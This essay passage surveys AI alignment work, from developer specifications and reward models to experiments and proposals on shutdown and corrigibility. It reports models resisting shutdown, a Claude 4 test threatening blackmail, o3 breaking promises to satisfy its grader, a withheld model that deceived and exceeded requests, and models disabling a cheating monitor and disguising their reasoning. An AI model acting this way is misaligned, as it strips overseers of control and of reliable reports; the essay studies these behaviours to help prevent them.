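Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document is a crucial part of training, and Claude models use it to write training examples and rank possible answers. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to look for what users want behind their literal words, and to prioritize not undermining human oversight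 over its other values. Claude is meant to keep that priority even when it is confident in its own judgement, because its developers can't yet verify that training gave it good values. In Russell's proposal, by contrast, the machine defers because of its own doubts.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also departs from Russell's first principle. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Models face uncertainty when those instructions are unclear. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It tells models to consider which actions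 are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate.

OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values because their instructions will not cover every situation. The first of the new version's five core values is faithfulness to human intent. The German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) describes a new section under which models should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious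 answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

Developers add RLHF and specifications late, though both change the language model itself. These methods remain close to what Russell calls the standard model, since developers choose the score and then optimise it. Developers gather new ratings and revise their specifications between versions, so they keep learning what people want, but most of that learning happens outside the language model.

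### Scores with a spread

Several groups have tried to put uncertainty back into the reward model. Wang and colleagues examined data in which several people had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. For 43 per cent of the answers, the ratings differed by at least 2 points, and 24 per cent received both low and high ratings.

The reward model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a score remains, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of scores for each answer. The distribution had separate peaks for 63 per cent of the answers that received both low and high ratings, but also for 38 per cent of those on which raters roughly agreed, so the peaks are only a rough guide to disagreement. Still, skipping the 30 per cent of pairs with the most uncertain scores raised the model's accuracy at picking the more helpful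 of two answers from 80.8 to 88.1 per cent.

By default, however, Wang and colleagues average the samples into the single score that standard RLHF requires, so the spread has no further effect on the language model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a probability to each possible rating. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses the uncertainty in training by reducing rewards where raters disagree.

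This kind of caution is a poor response to disagreement. In this example, half of a chatbot's users would rate answer A at 4 and answer B at 0, the other half would do the reverse, and everyone would rate a bland answer C at 2. Asking a user which answer they want lowers their rating by 0.1. The last column shows the average rating minus 0.4 standard deviations, a penalty that Wang and colleagues also tested.

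| Reply | First half of users | Second half | Average | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then give A or B | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A single score makes A, B and C look equally good, and the penalty favours C. More ratings would not help, because people really do disagree, but asking the user settles the choice immediately.

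### Teaching models to ask

Without special training, models are bad at judging when to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on conversations in which a customer sometimes referred ambiguously to one of several objects. By default, a model asked a question in 51.9 per cent of the cases that needed none, and it asked nothing in 73.9 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to do something, such as add an item to the cart.

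Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small open model to ask better questions. They valued a question by how much its answer was expected to improve the result, as in Good's theorem. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model being trained could question a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of the removed details that its final description included.

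When the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail, it recovered 27.7 per cent of them before training and 78.2 per cent afterwards. When it could ask no questions, it recovered about 14 per cent both before and after training, so almost all the gain came from asking. Seventy-six people then used the assistants to recreate a picture. They came closer to the original, answered fewer questions and finished sooner with the trained assistant.

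The trained assistant was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when the number was set for it. Its training always used a set number of questions, so it had never practised this decision. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience, but it did no better with such users than the ordinary version.

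This work is close to an assistance game in form. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains a model to question users before a long research task, treats the user's full intention as a hidden state that stays fixed throughout the conversation, like θ. A model trained this way has learned that users have information it needs, which is also the reason for waiting in the off-switch game. But its questions are about the details of a task it assumes it should complete. None of these experiments tests whether the same habit would lead a model to accept being stopped.

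### Three models that kept going

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Thorstad describes in detail, did test that. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems, and the models had to run a command to get each one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. Ten of the models mostly let this happen. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and carried on working in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

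Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the share of runs in which they resisted to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the instruction was worded to apply even if the task was unfinished, and in 2 per cent when it was worded to take priority over every other instruction.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind followed this up by telling three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep requesting problems. The models stopped resisting. They also stopped when the researchers explained that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more, so the models were probably just trying to finish the job they had been given.

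Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. Another example is a 2025 test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails and threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown. But Thorstad doubts that the results are strong evidence about catastrophes. Schlatter and colleagues studied one task, in which continuing did no real harm. Most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and clearer requests removed much of it.

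That is a fair reading of the danger, but it is less reassuring about uncertainty. Russell's machine is meant to handle unclear instructions, and it should treat the shutdown notice as a sign that somebody may want it to stop. These three models behaved more like his coffee-fetching robot until someone told them which instruction took priority. They all date from 2025, so the percentages are not a guide to the more capable systems released since.

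The experiment also shows how much a test's result can depend on its wording. Testers who included the strictest instruction from the start would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also behave well in tests for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models try to get high marks from their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers, when users or developers want something else. This motive is hard to distinguish from trying to do what developers want, because the grader normally rewards the same behavior.

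The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. The other version swapped the two preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed that tool to finish its programming task.

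| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These versions of o3 were trained only for capability, with no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. Learning that the company's leaders wanted honesty had little effect on its behaviour, but learning that the grader wanted honesty changed it almost completely. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The trend was clear in some tests of programming style choices and weak or uncertain in others.

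Like the machine in an assistance game, the late version doesn't take its objective as given, and it adjusts to evidence about what somebody wants. But training had rewarded it for predicting the grader's judgement, so its uncertainty about the objective became uncertainty about how to score well with the grader.

This weakens both testing and further training, the usual ways to find and repair faults after a model is trained. If a model that cares about honesty and a model that cares about its score pass a test equally often, passing provides no evidence about which one the developers have. Training a model against the faults that a test reveals may only teach it what the grader rewards in that kind of situation. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.5 took the conflict between the grader and the user to be a trap and sided with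 the user.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

Testing a finished model can still work. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

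A machine that is uncertain about what its user wants should check with the user, and this matters more when the machine can work without help. Before any customer was affected, OpenAI found in testing that its model didn't do this, which is a success for late testing. But the company had already paid to train the model, and the only sure remedy was not to release it. This model's faults were also visible, and the tests can't show how many they would have missed in a model that was better at pleasing its testers.

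Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company under more commercial pressure could have seen the same results and gone ahead.

### Following instructions instead

Carlsmith thinks that training of roughly the current kind could produce safe motives. He works at Anthropic and was a lead author of its constitution, so he is close to the methods he defends, though he writes for himself. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, divides the problem into four steps:

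1. Make sure the AI follows instructions on *safe inputs*, meaning situations in which it could not successfully go rogue.
2. Make sure it is not faking good behaviour there to mislead its developers.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until there is good reason to expect that it will also follow instructions on *dangerous inputs*, where going rogue would succeed.
4. Give it instructions for those situations that rule out going rogue.

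The central difficulty is that nobody can safely test the third step directly, because a failure on a dangerous input could be catastrophic. Carlsmith considers the first three steps deep scientific challenges and the fourth comparatively easy. He calls the list a way of breaking down the problem and doubts that it counts as a plan.

His approach avoids two of the main problems with Russell's. A machine that defers because people know more than it does has less reason to defer as it learns, but one that simply follows instructions should stop when told, however much it has learned. Its developers also don't need a prior that covers everything people might want, only instructions that exclude a much smaller set of actions, such as disabling oversight.

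Russell could answer that King Midas also gave an instruction, and got exactly what he asked for. A machine that follows instructions literally still has the problem of badly stated objectives, and one that follows them as intended has to work out what people intend. Ruling out rogue behaviour would prevent the worst results, but to do its job well the machine would still need something like Russell's uncertainty about what people want, or at least a habit of asking them.

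The experiments with o3 are a more serious threat to Carlsmith's approach. On safe inputs, a model that pursues a high score will follow instructions whenever it predicts that a grader will reward this, so it can appear to have passed the first step. On a dangerous input, there may be no grader, or the model may be able to take control of the grading. Carlsmith's second and third steps are meant to handle such cases, but they depend on research that has not yet succeeded. Russell's theorems explain why a machine with the right kind of uncertainty would defer, but not how to give a neural network that uncertainty.

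The two approaches could work together. A model could treat an order to stop as final, whatever it believed about the person giving it, and treat everything else people say and do as evidence about what they want.

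## Can safety be built into an objective without uncertainty about preferences?

It is hard to make an order to stop final, because a machine that obeys every such order may still try to influence whether it receives one. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with uncertain motives and a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would target the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposed designing the AI's objective to make it indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to do this. The plan doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about what people want.

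### Compensating a machine for being switched off

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what such an objective would have to achieve for a machine with a shutdown button. The machine should:

1. shut down when someone presses the button
2. have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed
3. have no incentive to press it or get someone else to
4. build other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too
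5. otherwise do its normal job.

They then tested utility indifference against this list. The programmers supply a utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The machine maximises U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does. The term f is compensation, and it depends on the action a that the machine takes before it finds out about the button:

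f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

If the machine expects 10 from normal work and 1 from shutting down, the compensation is 9, so it expects 10 either way. It will not spend any effort on changing the chance of being switched off. When someone presses the button, the compensation is already settled, so the machine can improve its score only by shutting down properly.

The compensation also covers losses that the machine ought to avoid. Suppose it is writing software to control construction machinery, and normal work is worth 10 if the software includes a stop command and 10.01 if it doesn't. Without the command, the cranes keep moving after a shutdown, which U_S scores at −1,000. But the compensation grows to cancel that loss, so the machine still expects 10.01 without the command and 10 with it. It therefore leaves the command out, which violates the fourth condition.

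The machine can also benefit from arranging its own shutdown. Suppose normal work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the machine builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value of normal work, given that the button is not pressed, is now 10, and after tails the machine receives the same amount as compensation. The machine therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button doesn't change how the coin lands.

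*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the machine's goal instead of balancing it against the machine's task. If such a machine worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people about its abilities. But Soares and colleagues had pointed out that if a machine with this goal couldn't press the off button itself, it might do harm to make people press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* argues that this danger is not so serious.

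### Scoring actions as if the machine had refused

Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses reasoning of this kind to turn almost any goal into one that accepts changes. The method gives the machine a free way to refuse a shutdown or any other change to its goal. Disabling the switch or deceiving people then only wastes effort, since refusing would achieve the same thing. The machine's score for an action is the total reward that the original goal would be expected to receive if the machine took the action and refused all changes. It receives this score whether it refuses or not, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

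score(action, accept) = Q(action, refuse) + δ

score(action, refuse) = Q(action, refuse)

Here Q is the expected total reward under the original goal. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a target. On the direct route, it has a 90 per cent chance of receiving a shutdown request at one point. It can take a detour to press a button that blocks requests, but this reduces the reward to 9. The bonus is 0.5.

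| Robot's choice | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |
| Block requests first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Block requests first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by refusing. If the designers simply banned refusal, it would block requests first, because 9 is better than 1. After the transformation, it does best by taking the direct route and accepting.

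The machine considers only its immediate score, which it receives before it acts. The score includes a long-term forecast, so the machine can still plan ahead, but it gains nothing from preserving its goal. The coin trick also stops working. Building the arm doesn't affect the coin, and the score is calculated as if the machine would refuse the shutdown anyway, so building the arm scores no higher than watching.

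Hudson tested a version of the robot example in a simulated grid with 64 training runs. Shutdown requests arrived 90 per cent of the time. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs in one layout and 92 per cent in another, while ordinary agents did so in less than 10 per cent. Agents hard-coded to accept requests learned to block them before they arrived in 63 and 80 per cent of runs respectively, like the faulty robot in Carey's games that took a path around its off switch.

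A second experiment used language models. Three models received programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, along with information that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat in their reasoning. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the figure fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the models still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, so the transformation reduced their resistance to being caught without improving their objective. Prompting is also a limited test, because none of the models had been trained on the transformed goal.

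The method does not discourage the machine from blocking changes when it loses nothing by doing so, so designers have to make sure that it always loses something. The basic version also gives the machine no reason to build other machines that accept correction. Hudson extends it by penalising actions that create machines that do not accept correction, but the proof assumes that designers already know which actions those are.

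### Putting obedience before the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts with a negative result. No single reward function can meet all five of Soares's conditions in every environment if the environments may include an off switch, a way to tamper with rewards, and catastrophes that the reward function wrongly scores as good. Nayebi therefore gives the machine five separate objectives, in order of priority:

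1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for a human decision, and −1 for acting without one or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing whether the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals is, which discourages irreversible actions.
5. *The task*: the ordinary usefulness of the result.

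The machine maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that gains on lower-ranked terms can't make up for losses on higher-ranked ones. In the earlier file-deletion example, the task was worth between −20 and 20. Suppose the weights are 83, 60, 42, 41 and 1. Acting without asking loses 2 × 83 = 166 on deference. The most the machine could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task is 2 × 42 + 41 + 2 × 20 = 165, so it always asks.

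Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a one-round off-switch game is to wait for the human, leave the switch working and tell the truth, then do the task as well as those priorities allow. The result holds however often the human makes mistakes and whatever information each side has. Nayebi's assistant would therefore wait for the careful owner who blocked 60 per cent of good deletions, whereas an assistant in an assistance game bypassed that owner.

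Further theorems allow for imperfect learning, for many rounds, and for machines that create other machines. In the one-round case, the chance of failure is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × error in the objectives)

where C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. For the weights above, C is about 2.3. If both errors are 0.001, the limit is about 1.2 per cent, but if both are 0.05, it is 58 per cent. Widening the gaps helps only if the errors don't grow with the weights. The error in the objectives is also the largest one in any situation, so a single bad mistake makes the guarantee useless. If a programmer reversed the sign of the deference objective, as in Carey's example of a faulty formula, the limit would be far above 100 per cent.

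The definitions matter too. A machine can mislead someone by choosing which true things to say, and the truthfulness objective gives such a message the highest score. If the task objective is wrong, the machine may have a reason to mislead people about its plans in this way. Soares and colleagues objected similarly to penalties for deception, which they thought would encourage a machine to look for kinds of influence that the definition missed. They compared adding such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, which is not the sensible repair.

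Nayebi's other negative result is that no program can decide, for every machine that attackers have altered, whether it will ever break the conditions. The proof uses Turing's result that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). An attacker could, for example, make a machine that runs some program in the background and disobeys only if that program stops. Auditors can still check efficiently what a machine will do over a limited number of steps. The result rules out a universal safety test for altered machines, but it doesn't prevent designers from proving that a particular design is safe.

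The February 2026 workshop version changes how the machine measures its impact. The machine now compares the result of an action with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Nayebi also suggests penalising the machine for changing its own objectives or getting people to change them. Corrections that people would have made anyway do not count against it.

### Machines that ignore how long they will run

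In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks which ordinary features of a competent agent make it interfere with a shutdown button, and proves three theorems about this. Under some conditions that seem mild, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.

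The second theorem shows why a useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover 0 to 5 in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it has no preference between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 4 in a short run to 2 in a long one. For each long run, there can therefore be at most one short run where the agent has no preference between the two, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible comparisons between a short run and a long one. Under the third theorem, a patient agent will sometimes give up part of its goal now to influence the button later.

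Thorstad objects that the agent in the first theorem has not been asked to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but still drop it when told. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't mind whether it has tried to manipulate the shutdown button, which is unlikely if it cares about respecting people's wishes. This limits what the theorem shows about catastrophes. But Thornley wants protection in case training fails to make an agent care enough about those wishes, and he doubts that developers could train a strong and general enough aversion to manipulating the button.

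The second theorem assumes that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. Thornley proposes dropping this assumption and giving the agent incomplete preferences, like those of the person who could not rank political freedom against material security. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a complete run. Such an agent would always choose more facts over fewer in runs of equal length but choose at random between a short run and a long one.

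In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train this behaviour with a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length. Suppose each run is worth 1, but a second run of the same length is worth only 0.5. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5 over two runs. An agent that can't remember its last choice does better by tossing a coin each time, which earns 1.75 on average.

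Outside training, an agent will rarely know exactly how long it will run, so its choices will only change the probabilities of different run lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between run lengths won't give anything up to change those probabilities, just as someone with no preference between ice-cream flavours wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel. He calls this property *neutrality*. The following example applies it to an agent whose goal is to make paperclips.

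| Agent's choice | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if it runs longer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the results separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the agent stops early, and 3 instead of 2 if it runs longer, so the neutral agent allows shutdown even though its goal is bad.

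The argument requires that resisting shutdown make the agent worse off for at least one run length and better off for none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, but discusses exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button just because the site is convenient, so people should have several ways to shut it down. An agent might also treat surviving a struggle as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect 10 paperclips from a long run after resisting. Neutrality then no longer determines whether it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting.

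### Safety outside the objective

Two other proposals rely on the architecture around a machine rather than on giving it a reason to accept shutdown. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and others, describes systems with three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of the system's actions, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* either proves that the system will meet the specification or puts a numerical limit on the risk that it won't. The world model can be simple as long as it covers every effect relevant to the specification, and it should overestimate the danger where possible.

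The guarantee applies to the modelled world. The real risk is at most the risk that the verifier calculates plus the probability that the model has left out something relevant. If the verifier proves a risk below one in 100 million, the figure Russell wants, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, people can be sure only that the real risk is below about 1 per cent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes reliable world models as still difficult to build. It also lists two related lines of research: assembling large systems from small verified parts, and turning some of what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check. The second option has limits because people can write down how to do some things, such as steer a rocket, but not others, such as recognise a face.

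*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, which has no goals in the world and only explains and predicts. It would assign probabilities to many theories about the world. It could also act as a guardrail for another system by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high.

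Uncertainty about the world can limit harm. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm, averaged over all the theories, is above 0.1 per cent. If the true theory has a probability of at least 10 per cent, it contributes at least a tenth of its risk estimate to the average. The true risk of any action that passes is therefore at most 0.1 per cent / 0.1 = 1 per cent. The limit tightens as evidence makes the true theory more probable, which fits the claim that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power. But if none of the theories is close to the truth, there is no limit. An assistance game has the same problem when the prior excludes people's real preferences.

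*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the theory further. It argues that suitable training would make the predictor accurate and honest, then derives a limit on the risk of harm. The derivation relies on *consequence-invariance*, roughly the requirement that training must not favour an answer because of what the answer would cause. Without this property, a predictor might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The engineering is less developed than the theory, but the paper sets out requirements that a concrete design would have to meet.

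The 2025 paper acknowledges that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened. It proposes technical guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this. The search problem described earlier also applies to a guardrail on a powerful agent, since a thorough enough search will find the harmful plans that the guardrail misses. Averaging over theories should make the guardrail miss fewer of them, but would not correct a mistake that all the theories share.

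### What safety costs

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can carry a high safety tax, and uses POST agents as an example. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button gave them more time. Suppose the short game allows 1 coin and the longer one 10. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 10, while a POST agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5. Adding coins to the longer game increases the loss without limit. The trained agents still scored close to the maximum for usefulness, but only because Cullen and colleagues compared each run with the best possible run of the same length.

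Thornley could reply that working agents would not toss coins like this, because they would face uncertain run lengths. He derives a stronger rule for them, under which an agent adds up its results for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. This rule also has a drawback. In his example, an agent can earn its user $1 now or invest for a return of $3 later, if it is still running. With the two lengths weighted equally, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. That is sensible if the chance of an early shutdown is 1 per cent. But the agent would also invest if the chance were 99 per cent, when investing is worth 3 cents on average and earning now is worth $1. Hudson also criticises this feature, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Designers can choose different weights in advance,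 but the agent can't adjust them when it learns more about its chances.

The other designs have different drawbacks. Nayebi's machine requests approval whenever it can. If it makes 500 decisions a day and each takes someone ten seconds to approve, supervision takes about 83 minutes a day. It also accepts the human's mistakes, so it skips the good deletions that the overcautious owner blocks. A guaranteed safe system can do only what the verifier can certify, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls converting learned knowledge into verified code a form of capability reduction.

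Hudson's transformation has the strongest case for avoiding the tax. In theory, it does not reduce performance until someone requests a change, and in the grid experiment the transformed agents always reached the target when they could not receive a legitimate shutdown request. However, the agent needs good forecasts of what would happen if it refused a request, and it gets little practice at refusing once it has learned to accept. Hudson's solution is to let a choice to accept take effect only with some probability, which falls as training goes on.

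Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against POST agents, but it does not show that every solution carries a high tax. Whether a tax is acceptable also depends on how likely resistance is and how much harm it could do. A tax of 83 minutes a day would be absurd for a program that sorts photographs but easily justified for one that runs an electricity grid.

### What designers have to get right

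An assistance game gives a machine a reason to defer to people only if the machine's model of them is good enough. Alternative approaches replace this difficulty with others.

| Design | What designers must get right | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | The prior over preferences and the model of human behaviour | The machine stops deferring while it pursues the wrong objective |
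| Nayebi's ranked objectives | Definitions of deference, truthfulness and impact | The machine satisfies the definitions and still misleads people |
| Hudson's transformation | Forecasts of what refusing would lead to, and a cost for every way of blocking changes | The machine blocks a change by a free route |
| POST agents | A lack of preference between run lengths that lasts in new situations | The agent has the usual reasons to resist |
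| Guaranteed safe AI | The world model and the specification | The proof is valid but does not apply to the real world |
| Scientist AI | Theories that include one close to the truth, and a definition of harm | The guardrail lets harmful actions through |

Most of these requirements are narrower than knowing what people want, which is an advantage because a developer can test whether an agent chooses at random between short and long runs much more easily than whether it has understood its user. But any design that needs a definition of harm or impact still depends on human preferences. Thornley points out that even the meaning of "resisting shutdown" depends on them, because a machine that avoids shutdown is resisting if it does so by manipulating its user but not if it does so by doing good work. Unusually, his proposal doesn't require the machine to distinguish these cases.

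The narrower requirements also don't specify what the machine should do. A POST agent that makes unwanted paperclips will let people switch it off, but it may do a lot of damage before they notice the problem. Assistance games are meant to prevent that damage by having the machine learn what people want. Since Hudson's method works on almost any goal, designers could apply it to the objective of an assistance game. The machine would then learn what to do from people and still accept correction after it had nothing left to learn, which would answer Yudkowsky's main objection to Russell's proposal. Hudson's experiments used simpler goals, so they do not show whether the combination would work.
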